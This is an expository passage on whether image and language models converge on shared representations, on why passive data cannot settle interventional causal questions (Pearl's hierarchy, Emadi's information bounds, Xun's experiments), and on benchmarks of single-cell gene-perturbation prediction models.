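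The overlap expected by chance also fell, to less than one in a million, so an overlap of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times what unrelated models would reach. But it amounts to only about one shared neighbour for every twelve images. A change in content may explain part of the drop, because the largest collection came from the wider web and the smaller ones from Wikipedia. That change cannot easily explain why two image models, or two language models, kept an overlap of between 0.35 and 0.62 in the same large collections.

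The overlap between the image model and the language model stayed stable as the collection grew when Koepke and colleagues kept k, the number of neighbours compared, at 1% of the collection's size. For 15 million images, each list has 150,000 neighbours. Lists that long can show that both models group cars with cars, but not that they rank the same cars as most alike. The original test also used about 1%, with 10 neighbours out of 1,024.

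Stronger language models did not share more of the fine detail. In a collection of one million images, they lost their advantage at k = 10 but regained it when k was 1% of the collection. Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original small test with newer models. Those that did better on tests of knowledge and reasoning no longer overlapped more with DINOv2. The old trend partly held when the models were ranked by text prediction or by HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

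Koepke and colleagues tested whether the captions had left out too much by generating captions of up to 500 words for images from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into categories. They measured the distances between all pairs of images in each model, then correlated these distances across models. Longer captions raised the correlation between image and language models, but the gains stopped at between 100 and 250 words. At that point, the correlation was only 51–58% of that between two image models. Koepke and colleagues conclude that both kinds of model represent fine detail but organise it differently.

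In their own figures, the agreement between image and language models fell short of the agreement between image models by about as much between categories as within them. Within a single ImageNet category, the correlation between image and language models reached 77–85% of the level for two image models. Between categories, it was 0.79, or about 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of image models. The claim that the models agree on categories but disagree on details therefore rests mainly on the neighbour experiments.

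A model that groups cars mainly by pose may still represent the make, so a different arrangement is also not necessarily a representational gap. The neighbour experiments instead cast doubt on the prediction that models trained on images and models trained on text will end up with the same representation.

### Is the collapse real?

Later in 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the drop in overlap comes at least partly from how the test works. Ten neighbours among 1,024 images are the closest 1%, but ten among 15 million are the closest 0.00007%. If the number of neighbours stays fixed as the collection grows, the test compares the models over ever shorter distances, and their agreement can vary with distance.

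Shi and colleagues measured the effect on sets of 256 to 16,384 images. As the sets grew, the median overlap between image and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, but it stayed nearly stable when they kept k at a fixed share of the collection. How quickly the overlap fell depended on which models they compared. The table uses their median slopes to show the effect of doubling the number of images with k = 10.

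| Pair of models | Change in overlap when the number of images doubles |
|---|---|
| Two copies of a language model, trained from different random starts | −1% |
| Two image models | −14% |
| An image model and a language model | −33% |
| Unrelated models | −50% |

This explains why the scores of 0.135 and 0.008 do not measure the same quantity. But it does not show that image and language models agree on fine detail, because all the pairs faced the same shrinking distances, and the image-language pairs still lost neighbours much faster than pairs of the same modality. Koepke and colleagues had themselves described a larger collection as a finer test. The two groups disagree more about whether "collapse" is a good word for the facts than about the facts themselves.

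Shi and colleagues raise a more serious problem for the calibration by Gröger and colleagues. The chance level of CKA differs from layer to layer, and the layer with the highest chance level tends to determine the threshold τ for the best pair of layers. If that level grows faster with model size than the real score does, calibration lowers the scores of larger models more and can remove or even reverse a trend. The table gives the correlation between a language model's size and its CKA score with image models, before and after calibration of the best pair of layers.

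| Family of language models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, either halfway through the model or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its original direction in all four families. They conclude that convergence of the overall arrangement "remains open". Their evidence for it is limited, since the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each. The trends are also a weak basis for predicting what larger models will do, because an apparently minor choice reversed the trend for BLOOMZ at the middle layer. Like Huh and colleagues, Shi and colleagues had limited extreme values in the representations before comparing them. When they left out this step, the correlation with size went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92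 for neighbour overlap.

Caption quality also matters. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models, including recent ones, on several sets of captioned images. On DOCCI, which has detailed captions written by people, models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had more overlap with an image model (r = 0.66). The correlation was still 0.59 after the researchers cut the captions to a tenth of their length, but it was weaker on the noisy Wikipedia captions, at 0.46. This suggests that the levelling-off in the small test came partly from poor captions. Overlap did not rise significantly with scores on GSM8K, a maths test, so it tracks some abilities better than others.

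With good captions, the overlap between image and language models exceeded 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same modality. This image-language overlap was even higher than the overlap between the image and text halves of CLIP, a system trained to match pictures with captions. However, Herbst and colleagues compared 10 neighbours out of 1,024, so their results concern only the closest 1% and do not change the disagreement found in large collections.

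*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate which items a model links together from how far apart it places them, since CKA mixes the two. For each model, the researchers built a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. Larger models shared more links, even after calibration, but the trend flattened as the researchers required the links' lengths to agree more closely. They interpret this as convergence on a global structure of relations. Shi and colleagues reply that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees mostly repeat the neighbour test.

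Models also represent common concepts more similarly than rare ones. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, compared language models with text-embedding models (models that turn a passage into a list of numbers for search) on common English words. More frequent words shared more neighbours across models. They attribute this to sampling noise, which again shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. More text should therefore make models represent rare words more similarly, provided the text contains those words.

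### What would agreement prove?

If future models converged completely, it would be unlikely that each had its own arbitrary, fractured way of representing the world. But their shared representation could still be incomplete, because similarity scores compare models only with each other, not with the world.

The idealised proof assumes that each event produces a distinct record. Suppose instead that two diseases, z₁ and z₂, always produce the same record x. The probability of the record is then P(x) = P(z₁) + P(z₂), and the two diseases count as one event in any similarity calculated from the records. If two hospitals both lack the test that separates the diseases, models trained on their records could converge on the same table of similarities. Their neighbour overlap could be 1, the maximum, even though neither model could tell the diseases apart.

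Philosophers raise a related problem about what a shared state represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state becomes active for dogs and for horses in poor light. It might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "dog or badly lit horse" and always be right. If two models both had this state, their similarity score would be the same under either description. Landau and Keren recommend studying what a state does inside the model and how it contributes to success or failure at a task. This is close to altering a model's internal states to test whether it uses a concept.

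It is also uncertain what the models would be converging on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models share structure, but argues that representations cannot converge on a probability distribution over events, because such a distribution is not itself a representation. *An Ontology of Representations*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the more modest claim that models converge on the statistics of the world at human scale, not on objective reality. That would be enough to explain the results so far, because people took the photographs and wrote the captions, and they tend to record the same kinds of things in both.

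Shared training data may also lead models to make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of questions, and comparing their answers exposes most of the mistakes. If they fail on the same questions, both are wrong on 20%, and the second model adds no correct answers. They may also give the same wrong answers, in which case comparing them doesn't expose the mistakes. On a question with four options, two models that each pick a wrong option at random will pick the same one a third of the time. A higher rate points to a common cause. Neighbour overlap can't detect shared errors because it doesn't use the correct answers.

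Different models probably make many of the same errors. Kandpal and colleagues found that different web collections cover much the same facts, so a fact that is rare in one model's training data is probably rare in another's. Models also share weaknesses, such as the loss of accuracy in *TokenSwap* when pictures replaced words, although this doesn't establish how often two models give the same wrong answer to a question. If a hospital asks a second model to confirm a first model's diagnosis, their agreement should therefore count as weaker evidence than a second opinion based on different information, such as a new laboratory test.

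Finally, the shared model of reality in the idealised proof describes only how often events occur together. Two models could match it perfectly and still be unable to reliably predict what would happen if someone intervened.

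## Can a model learn from passive data what an intervention would do?

Passive data record what happened while nobody set any variable from outside. Except in special cases, they do not determine what an intervention would do, and neither a larger model nor more data of the same kind changes that. Experiments and extra assumptions can supply what is missing. Language models get some of both from text, because people write about causes and publish experimental results, so the limit applies to them only partly.

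### Setting a variable instead of observing it

A structural causal model precisely describes how data are generated. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines it by four components: observed variables, background variables from outside the system, a probability for each combination of background values, and a function for each observed variable that calculates its value from its direct causes and the background variables. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged.

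One of their examples is a game with two dice, where X is the sum and Y is the difference. If the sum is 2, both dice show 1, so the difference must be 0 and P(Y = 0 | X = 2) = 1. But if someone reports a sum of 2 whatever the dice show, the report carries no information about the dice. The difference is then 0 only when the dice match, which happens one time in six, so P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) = 1/6.

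The same distinction can reverse the apparent effect of a treatment. In another of their examples, a quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. 95% of the resistant patients have high blood pressure, and nobody else does. Doctors give a drug to 90% of the patients with high blood pressure and to 10% of the others. With the drug, every resistant patient survives and every other patient dies. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

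In the hospital's records, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones. But if everyone took the drug, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. The treated patients do well because most of them are resistant.

### Three worlds with the same data

A simpler case shows why no amount of passive data can settle such questions. Suppose two coins, X and Y, always agree, and both show heads (1) half the time. Three mechanisms could produce this pattern. X might be a fair coin that sets Y, Y might be a fair coin that sets X, or a hidden fair coin might set both.

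| World | Passive data | Chance that Y = 1 after do(X = 1) | Chance that X = 1 after do(Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X sets Y | Both 0 or both 1, half the time each | 1 | 1/2 |
| Y sets X | Both 0 or both 1, half the time each | 1/2 | 1 |
| A hidden cause sets both | Both 0 or both 1, half the time each | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A learner that sees only passive data receives the same input in all three worlds, so it must give the same answer in each. But the correct value of P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 1 in one world and 1/2 in the other two, so no single answer is right in all three. Thomas (2025) uses the same three structures in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* to prove the general point. A larger model would not help, because a model that predicts each coin from the other already makes no errors on the passive data.

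Passive data narrow the answer to a range. Half of the time, X would have been 1 anyway and Y would have been 1 too, so setting X to 1 changes nothing. The other half of the time, X would have been 0, and the data don't show what Y would have been if X had been set to 1. P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) must therefore lie between 1/2 and 1, and the three worlds include both extremes.

In the drug example, this reasoning puts survival between 21.5% and 92.5% if everyone took the drug, and between 22.7% and 51.7% if nobody did. These ranges overlap so much that data on who took the drug and who survived are not enough to tell whether it helps.

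### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about a system into three layers. The first, seeing, covers passive data, such as how often patients who take a drug survive. The second, doing, covers interventions, such as how many patients would survive if everyone took the drug. The third, imagining, covers what would have happened in particular cases, such as whether a patient who died untreated would have lived with the drug.

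Bareinboim and colleagues proved that, for almost all structural causal models, data from one of these layers cannot settle every question about the layer above it, a result they call the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. In almost all cases, some other model produces the same passive data but gives different answers about interventions.

"Almost all" here means that the exceptions to the theorem take up no volume in the space of all structural causal models. A line drawn on a dartboard, for example, has no area, so a dart that lands at a random point has zero probability of hitting it, even though the line contains infinitely many points. But real mechanisms are not picked at random from the space of models. If they tend to follow simple patterns, a learner that assumes those patterns may often be right. The theorem still rules out getting the answer from the data without any such assumption.

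In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested mathematically whether a sufficiently powerful neural network would find the true mechanism anyway. They defined a neural causal model, in which a neural network calculates each variable from its direct causes and from random numbers between 0 and 1. They proved that for any structural causal model whose variables take finitely many values and do not influence each other in a circle, some neural causal model gives the right answer to every question in all three layers.

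They then proved that the theorem applies to these networks too. Besides the network with the right answers, there are almost always others that match the passive data perfectly but are wrong about interventions. Training on passive data gives no reason to prefer the right one. More parameters let a network represent more mechanisms, but it could already represent the true one, and they don't add the information needed to select it.

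### How much is missing?

The theorem does not establish how much information is missing. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures the amount in bits. In the paper's main example, it grows with the square of the number of variables.

The example has one root variable and two layers, A and B, of m variables each. With m = 10, there are 21 variables. The root is a fair coin, and every variable in layer A copies it. Each variable in A may or may not link to each variable in B, so there are 10 × 10 = 100 possible links. A variable in B is 1 only if the root and all the A variables linked to it are 1.

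When nobody intervenes, every variable has the same value as the root, however the links are chosen. All 2^100 (about 10^30) ways to choose the links therefore produce identical passive data. Specifying the right one takes 100 bits of information, none of which the passive data contain. If all the choices are equally likely, a learner with unlimited passive data has at most a 2^−100 chance of getting all the effects right.

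Experiments reveal the links quickly. If a researcher sets one A variable to 0, every B variable linked to it is always 0, while the others are 0 only half of the time. This shows which of the ten B variables are linked to that A variable, so doing the same for each of the ten A variables tests all 100 possible links.

Emadi also showed that no cleverer plan can guarantee an answer with fewer settings. Let N be the number of models that fit the passive data and give different answers about interventions, and let R be the largest number of different results that any one setting could return. After t settings, a researcher can have seen at most R^t different sequences of results. If there are fewer sequences than models, at least two models must give the same sequence, and the researcher can't tell them apart. Success therefore requires

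R^t ≥ N

In the example, a setting shows at most whether each of the ten B variables has changed its behaviour, so R is at most 2^10 = 1,024. Since N = 2^100, t must be at least 10. This holds even if the researcher chooses each experiment based on earlier results or sets several variables at once.

The bound is on the number of settings, not trials, and it assumes that each setting reveals the exact probabilities. Real experiments often need many trials to estimate them, but few are needed here. If the root is 1, a single trial reveals all ten links, because only the linked B variables are 0. If the root is 0, the trial reveals nothing, so each setting takes two trials on average, or 20 in total. A researcher who also sets the root to 1 would need only ten.

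Larger systems have a larger gap. With m = 100, there are 201 variables and 10,000 possible links, and 100 settings would be necessary and sufficient. Emadi designed the example to make passive data reveal as little as possible, so it is a worst case, not an estimate for real systems. Even if each predicted distribution may be off by any fixed amount below 1/4, almost as much information is missing.

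Some questions remain open even after every possible experiment of this kind. Suppose X is a fair coin, and Y is either an independent fair coin or a fair coin that flips over whenever X is 1. In both cases, Y is heads half the time, whatever value a researcher gives X. The two mechanisms differ only in whether a different value of X would have changed Y on a particular occasion. Both give the same result in every experiment, so R = 1, and R^t stays at 1 however many experiments the researcher runs.

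### Assumptions that reduce the gap

Assumptions help by ruling out some of the models that fit the data. A common one is a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Emadi worked out how much information is still missing under several sets of assumptions about n binary variables.

| What the researcher assumes, besides having the passive data | Missing information about interventions |
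|---|---|
| Independent noise in each variable, and mechanisms from a fixed list | Up to the order of n² bits |
| Independent noise, every combination of values can occur, and every independence in the data reflects the graph | Up to the order of n log n bits |
| A known graph, independent noise, and every combination of values can occur | A fixed amount that does not grow with n |
| A known graph, but pairs of variables may share hidden causes | Of the order of n bits in Emadi's example |

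The reduction in the second row matters for large systems. With 201 variables, it lowers the limit from the order of 10,000 bits to roughly 1,250, plus a small correction. Hidden shared causes reopen the gap even when the researcher knows the graph, including which pairs of variables share a cause.

The drug example shows how a graph can replace an experiment. Suppose a researcher knows that doctors prescribed the drug on the basis of blood pressure and otherwise at random. The researcher can then compare treated and untreated patients who have the same blood pressure, and weight each group by its share of the population. All treated patients with high blood pressure survive, and they represent 23.75% of the population. Only 1.64% of treated patients with normal blood pressure survive, and they represent the other 76.25%. The calculation gives

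P(survival | do(drug)) = 1 × 0.2375 + 0.0164 × 0.7625 = 0.25

which is the correct answer, from passive data alone. It fails if doctors also responded to something missing from the records, such as how ill a patient looked. It also needs some treated and some untreated patients in each group, which is why Emadi requires that every combination can occur.

Xia and colleagues built this kind of knowledge into their neural causal models. Given a causal graph, their algorithm checks whether the graph and the passive data together determine the effect of an intervention, and estimates the effect if they do. Under other assumptions, passive data can reveal the direction of an effect even without a graph. For example, if all effects are linear, the noise terms are independent and none follows a bell curve, passive data are enough to identify the whole causal structure.

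All these methods need assumptions that come from outside the data. Passive records can sometimes contradict an assumption, for instance when two variables are correlated but the causal graph implies they are independent. They generally can't prove that no hidden cause exists.

### Causal confusion and the scaling hypothesis

A model is causally confused if it treats a correlation as the effect of an action. Some critics of scaling expect larger models to remain confused because most of their training consists of predicting a fixed set of records. Even the best possible prediction of those records can be a bad guide to action.

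In the drug example, suppose a hospital trains a model on its records to predict survival from treatment. A perfect predictor would give treated patients a 74% chance of survival, and a larger model or more records would only bring the prediction closer to that figure. If the hospital then lets the model choose the treatment with the higher predicted survival, every patient gets the drug, and survival falls from 44% when doctors chose to 25%. The predictions were accurate for the old records, but they depended on a link between treatment and resistance that disappeared when the model started choosing treatments.

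Data from more hospitals may not fix this. If hospitals prescribe the drug differently, the correlation between treatment and survival will differ between them too. A model that can't tell the hospitals apart will learn an average of these correlations, which may be wrong for every hospital and still doesn't describe the drug's effect.

The argument is strongest when the records leave out the reasons for people's decisions. If the records also include blood pressure, the model will correctly predict survival with and without the drug in each blood-pressure group. It will then give the drug only to patients with high blood pressure, raising survival to 47%. Fuller records can thus remove some causal confusion without an experiment.

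A large model might also infer a cause that nobody recorded, if other variables contain evidence of it. The two coins provide no such evidence, so a model could consider a hidden cause but couldn't confirm it. Further training on the results of actions is another possible remedy. The disagreement is largely about how much of this training a model would need. If a little is enough, fixing causal confusion adds only modestly to the work of scaling, but if a model needs extensive new data from each area where it acts, the confusion could limit what scaling achieves.

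Thomas argues, more radically, that progress towards general intelligence is limited by theory rather than by data or scale. He draws on the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch, who hold that knowledge grows when people propose explanations that do not follow from observations and then try to refute those explanations. On this view, data alone cannot determine even which physical action counts as "setting X". Thomas also argues that a language model's architecture, vocabulary and maximum input length fix the hypotheses it can represent, and that training only selects among them.

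He also uses the three worlds to argue against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If large models converge on the statistics of passive data, they will represent the two coins identically in all three worlds, so no calculation from that representation alone can give the right answer about do(X = 1) in every world. He accepts that a separate output component could supply causal assumptions, but he expects that training it together with the representation would push the representation to distinguish worlds with the same passive data. That would undermine the idea of a single best representation.

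This is a sound objection to a strong reading of the Platonic hypothesis, but it doesn't show that theory is the main obstacle. In Emadi's example, the learner needs ten experiments and no new theory, but it starts with a complete list of possible mechanisms. Thomas is most concerned with problems where the right explanation isn't on the list. It is less clear whether language models are confined to such a list. A network with a fixed architecture can still write down a hypothesis that isn't in its training data and then test it with a tool. The claim also depends partly on Thomas's definition of intelligence as efficiency in creating explanatory knowledge, which separates it from competence at using that knowledge.

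### Text contains the results of experiments

The theorem concerns learners whose data are purely observational, but language models also train on reports of interventions, including clinical trials, laboratory reports and accounts of programmers who changed a line of code to see what happened. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that the experimental data in a scientific paper are still interventional for someone who only reads the paper. A model that learns from a published trial that a drug lowers survival has learned the effect of an intervention without carrying one out.

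Text can also supply assumptions. A medical textbook might explain that doctors prescribe a drug based on blood pressure, which is the information needed to calculate the drug's effect from ordinary records. In this respect, language models are much like most people, who know that smoking causes cancer without having run a study.

More text of the usual kind should therefore close some gaps about interventions, but only where someone has reported the experiment or other knowledge implies the result. If the training text reported seven of the ten settings in Emadi's example, 30 possible links would still be unknown, and about a billion models would fit the text. The problem Kandpal and colleagues found with rare facts, that models learn them poorly from a handful of documents, also applies to rarely reported experiments.

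### Learning how to experiment

A model trained on such reports might learn only to repeat the causal facts it has read. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether models can learn the more general skill of running experiments and using the results. They trained agents purely by imitation, on recordings of an expert that first intervened on each variable in a system and then used what it discovered to reach a goal.

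Their simplest environment had five variables, A to E, with a new set of causal links in each episode. The agent had five steps to set variables and observe the effects. It was then told to make one of the variables as large as possible. D never influenced E in the training episodes, even indirectly. In the test episodes, D was the main influence on E, so the agent had to discover a kind of link it had never encountered.

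The agents obtained close to the best possible reward. Their choices were closer to the optimal ones than to those of simpler rules, such as repeating the intervention that had produced the highest value or following correlations. In a version with ten variables, only five of which mattered in each episode, the agents learned to experiment on just the relevant ones, including in combinations absent from training.

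Lampinen and colleagues also tested the language model Chinchilla, which had been trained only to predict text. It had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward, by altering objects and observing the results. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which the answer was always one of two properties. Chinchilla could solve new cases in which the answer was the third property, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

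These results don't contradict the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, because the agents learned a procedure from recordings but obtained the facts about each new system by intervening on it. In follow-up tests, agents that could only observe a new system failed. The systems were also small and had no feedback loops, and the recordings showed an expert experimenter. Lampinen and colleagues do not claim that learning from recordings works as well as learning by acting.

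The finding suggests that training on more accounts of experiments may teach a model which experiment to run and how to interpret the outcome, although it cannot reveal the result of an experiment that nobody has run. A model that can act could then run the experiment and close a gap that its training data left open.

### Models that act

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns from their consequences, so it produces its own interventional data. A coding model intervenes when it changes a program and runs the tests. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) distinguishes learning by acting from learning from records of what other agents did, where hidden causes can mislead the learner as they do in medical data. It argues that more data, memory and computation will not by themselves solve every decision problem, but it does not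 treat the problems as a fundamental barrier.

Imitating an expert causes a problem when the expert knew something the records omit. Suppose doctors could recognise resistant patients by sight and gave the drug only to them. A model trained on the records would learn that a prescription is a sign of resistance. If it later prescribed the drug itself, it might treat its own prescription as evidence that the patient was resistant. Further training on the consequences of its actions could teach it that its own prescriptions are not evidence of resistance.

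Even a model that can act can't run every experiment it would learn from. It can run a program thousands of times an hour, but it can't give thousands of patients an untested drug, rerun an economic policy or wait ten years for the outcome of each trial. The ability to act should therefore close gaps fastest where experiments are cheap, quick and harmless. Elsewhere, how many experiments people are willing to run may matter more than the size of the model.

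### Does more interventional data help?

If passive data are the problem, training models on a larger share of interventional data might help. In July 2026, Xun's *Evidence-Type Competition* tested this with small language models and artificial worlds of 5 to 12 variables. In every main test world, a hidden cause made X and Y negatively correlated, even though increasing X increased Y. The model saw four records from a world, then predicted Y for several values of do(X = x). Xun checked whether its predictions rose or fell as x increased.

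Xun first raised the share of interventional examples in training from 0% to 100% while still showing the model only passive records from each test world. The share of worlds in which it got the direction right did not steadily improve:

| Interventional share of training examples | Share of worlds with the right direction |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.3 |
| 30% | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.4 |
| 70% | 0.4 |
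| 100% | 0.4 |

Xun attributes the 0.5 at the start to luck. As the share of interventional data grew, the models predicted larger effects, but they still took the direction of those effects from the correlation in the records.

This is weaker evidence against interventional data than it may seem. A model can't tell from four passive records whether a new world has a hidden cause, and experiments on other worlds help only if the worlds have something in common. In training, the correlation gave the right direction for most pairs of variables, so copying it was a reasonable strategy on average.

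In a second, more informative comparison, Xun trained separate models entirely on interventional questions but varied the evidence given with the questions. Some models saw passive records, some saw the results of experiments on X, and some saw both. Xun then tested them on the same 50 worlds.

| Evidence from the test world | Right direction | Almost no effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
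| Passive records only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Passive records and experiments | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Experiments only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The models did far better with experiments alone than with the same kind of evidence plus passive records. Xun then deleted the passive records at test time for the model trained on both, without retraining it. Its average predicted effect rose from −9% to 56% of the true effect. This is a representational gap in which a model has an ability but does not use it. The model could work out the direction of the effect from experiments, but misleading correlations in its input suppressed that ability.

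The score of 41 out of 50 probably overstates the ability, because every effect in those worlds was positive and the models had learned to predict positive effects. On 50 worlds adapted from CLadder, a test of causal reasoning, the model trained only on experiments got the direction wrong in 24 of the 27 worlds with negative effects. Xun then retrained the models with positive and negative effects mixed at random. On worlds like those in training, the retrained experiments-only model predicted effects about 74% of the true size, so it had learned to infer the direction from the evidence. But it was still biased towards positive effects on the CLadder worlds. The model retrained on both kinds of evidence predicted almost no effect, even on worlds like those in training.

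Most of these models had about 26 million parameters. Xun repeated part of the comparison with a 930-million-parameter model. With both kinds of evidence, the larger model got the direction wrong in 14 of the 44 worlds where it gave a readable answer, compared with 3 of 50 with experiments alone. But with experiments alone, it was right in only 14 worlds and predicted almost no effect in 33, much worse than the small model. Xun could not determine whether the cause was too little training or unsuitable settings, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of scale.

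The worlds were also artificial, and nobody has shown that large language models neglect experimental evidence in the same way. Cell biologists can test models against real interventions, because they can switch off individual genes and measure the response.

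## What happened when cell models had to predict experiments?

Experiments that switch genes on or off in a cell directly test whether models trained mainly on passive data can predict interventions. In a 2025 comparison, seven deep-learning models failed to consistently beat simple rules, such as always predicting the average response. Flawed scoring explains part of that result, and some newer models do better. Adding experimental data has improved predictions most reliably, while making models larger has not consistently helped.

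### Measuring what a gene does

When a gene is active, the cell copies it into RNA. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA molecules from each gene in each cell, producing a list of up to tens of thousands of numbers per cell. Public databases now hold data on over 100 million cells, according to *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues, 2026). Developers have trained "foundation models" on millions of these mostly undisturbed cells. They hope that a model that has learned how genes vary together will need only a few experiments to predict the effect of changing one.

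Researchers obtain interventional data by using CRISPR tools to lower or raise a gene's activity, which they call a perturbation, and then sequencing the cells. Sequencing destroys a cell, so nobody can measure the same cell before and after. Researchers compare averages instead:

effect of X = average expression in cells with X perturbed − average expression in control cells

"Expression" here is the logarithm of a gene's RNA count, adjusted for how much RNA the machine captured from each cell. The model must predict this list of differences for a perturbation missing from its training data.

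### The simple baselines

A useful model should at least beat predictions that take almost no biological knowledge.

| Baseline | Prediction |
|---|---|
| No change | The expression of the control cells |
| Average response | The average expression across all perturbations in the training data |
| Additive | For two genes perturbed together, the sum of their separate effects |
| Linear model | The average response plus an adjustment for the gene perturbed |

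For example, suppose a gene's expression is 5 in control cells, 6 after perturbation A and 5.5 after perturbation B. The additive baseline predicts 5 + 1 + 0.5 = 6.5 for A and B together.

The linear model describes each measured gene and each perturbation with a short list of numbers, ten in the main comparison. It predicts

Y ≈ G·W·Pᵀ + b

where G holds the lists for the measured genes, P holds the lists for the perturbations and b is the average response. W is a small table of weights fitted to the training data. If a new perturbation has a list similar to that of a known one, the model predicts a similar effect.

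### Seven deep-learning models against the baselines

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, Geneformer, scBERT and UCE) and two other deep-learning models, GEARS and CPA. Geneformer, scBERT and UCE are not mainly meant to predict perturbation effects, so the researchers added a linear step that turned these models' representations into predictions.

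The first test, on pairs of genes, used data from an earlier experiment that had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs in K562, a line of human leukaemia cells. The researchers trained the models on all the single-gene results and 62 of the pairs, then tested them on the other 62. They measured the distance between predicted and observed expression for the 1,000 most active genes, and repeated the test with five random splits. Every model had a substantially larger error than the additive baseline, which used no data from pairs.

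The additive baseline fails when two genes interact, meaning that their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Across the 124 pairs and 1,000 measured genes, the researchers found 5,035 such interactions among 124,000 possible ones, or about 4%. None of the models detected these interactions better than the no-change baseline, which in effect flags an interaction wherever the separate effects add up to a large change. The models mostly predicted joint effects smaller than the sum. They rarely predicted larger ones, and were even more rarely right when they did.

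For most genes, scGPT, UCE and scBERT gave the same prediction whatever the perturbation. This is a clear representational gap, because the experiments had different results.

The second test covered single genes that had not been perturbed in the training data. It used three datasets, with 24 to 210 test perturbations each. Again, no deep-learning model consistently beat the average response or the linear model.

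Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues then put representations from other sources into the linear model. The model beat the average response when it used gene representations from scGPT or scFoundation, but it did not consistently beat the version that used only the training data. It consistently beat everything else when it used perturbation representations from a separate set of experiments, which were on a different cell line for two of the three datasets. Pretraining on millions of passive records therefore added little, while a second set of experiments clearly helped.

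The comparison was careful in several ways. The researchers asked the models' developers to review the code, and they gave UCE and scBERT the true activity of the perturbed gene after the experiment. They also found no difference between versions of UCE with four and 33 layers. But they used only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines, and did not remove perturbations that might have failed. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) found in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that the standard copy of one dataset, which Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had used, labelled some perturbed cells as controls.

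### Does the average win because of the scoring?

A common score is the correlation, across genes, between the predicted and observed effects. On three datasets, Wong and colleagues found that the average response scored 0.07 higher than GEARS and 0.10 higher than scGPT. On the 20 genes that changed most, scGPT scored 0.04 higher than the average response, a difference that could be chance. They say the average does well because cells with different genes perturbed usually look much alike.

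*Systema* (Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues, 2025) studied this similarity in ten datasets. In RPE1, a line of retinal cells, 46% of perturbed cells were in the phase before a cell copies its DNA, compared with 25% of control cells. Many different perturbations damage these cells' chromosomes, which makes the cells stop dividing. A model can therefore predict much of the difference between perturbed and control cells without knowing which gene the researchers perturbed.

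A small calculation shows how much this can inflate a score. Suppose each effect is the sum of a shared part and a specific part, which are unrelated across genes and have variances V_s and V_e. A model that always predicts the shared part gets a correlation of

√(V_s / (V_s + V_e))

If the shared and specific parts are equally large, a model that predicts the shared part perfectly but gives the same answer for every perturbation scores about 0.71. A model that predicted the specific part perfectly and missed the shared part would get the same score.

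Real scores followed this pattern. Across the ten datasets, the amount of shared change correlated at 0.91 with scGPT's score and at 0.95 with GEARS's. Viñas Torné and colleagues then measured each effect relative to the average perturbed cell instead of the control cells, which removes most of the shared change. All methods scored low on single genes missing from the training data, with scGPT slightly ahead.

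They did find some signal in scGPT. It was especially accurate for genes involved in basic processes such as making proteins. It could also partly predict which perturbations would make chromosomes unstable, scoring 0.73 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They suggest that pretraining on cell atlases may have helped.

Their objection applies less to the main test by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, which measured the distance between predicted and observed expression without subtracting expression in control cells. But most genes barely respond to a given perturbation, so a model could predict the few affected genes much better and hardly reduce its overall error. In one test in *OCCAM* (2026), predicting no change gave an average error of 0.02957, and predicting the average response gave 0.02896, only 2% lower.

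*Diversity by Design* (2025) proposes giving more weight to the genes that respond and comparing every score with both a null prediction and a repeat of the experiment. Under these rules, the average response scores no better than the null prediction, and models that capture specific effects score highest. This is a good reason not to treat the average response as a strong model of biology. The new rules also penalise the models tested in 2025 that made nearly the same prediction for every perturbation.

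### Models trained on experiments

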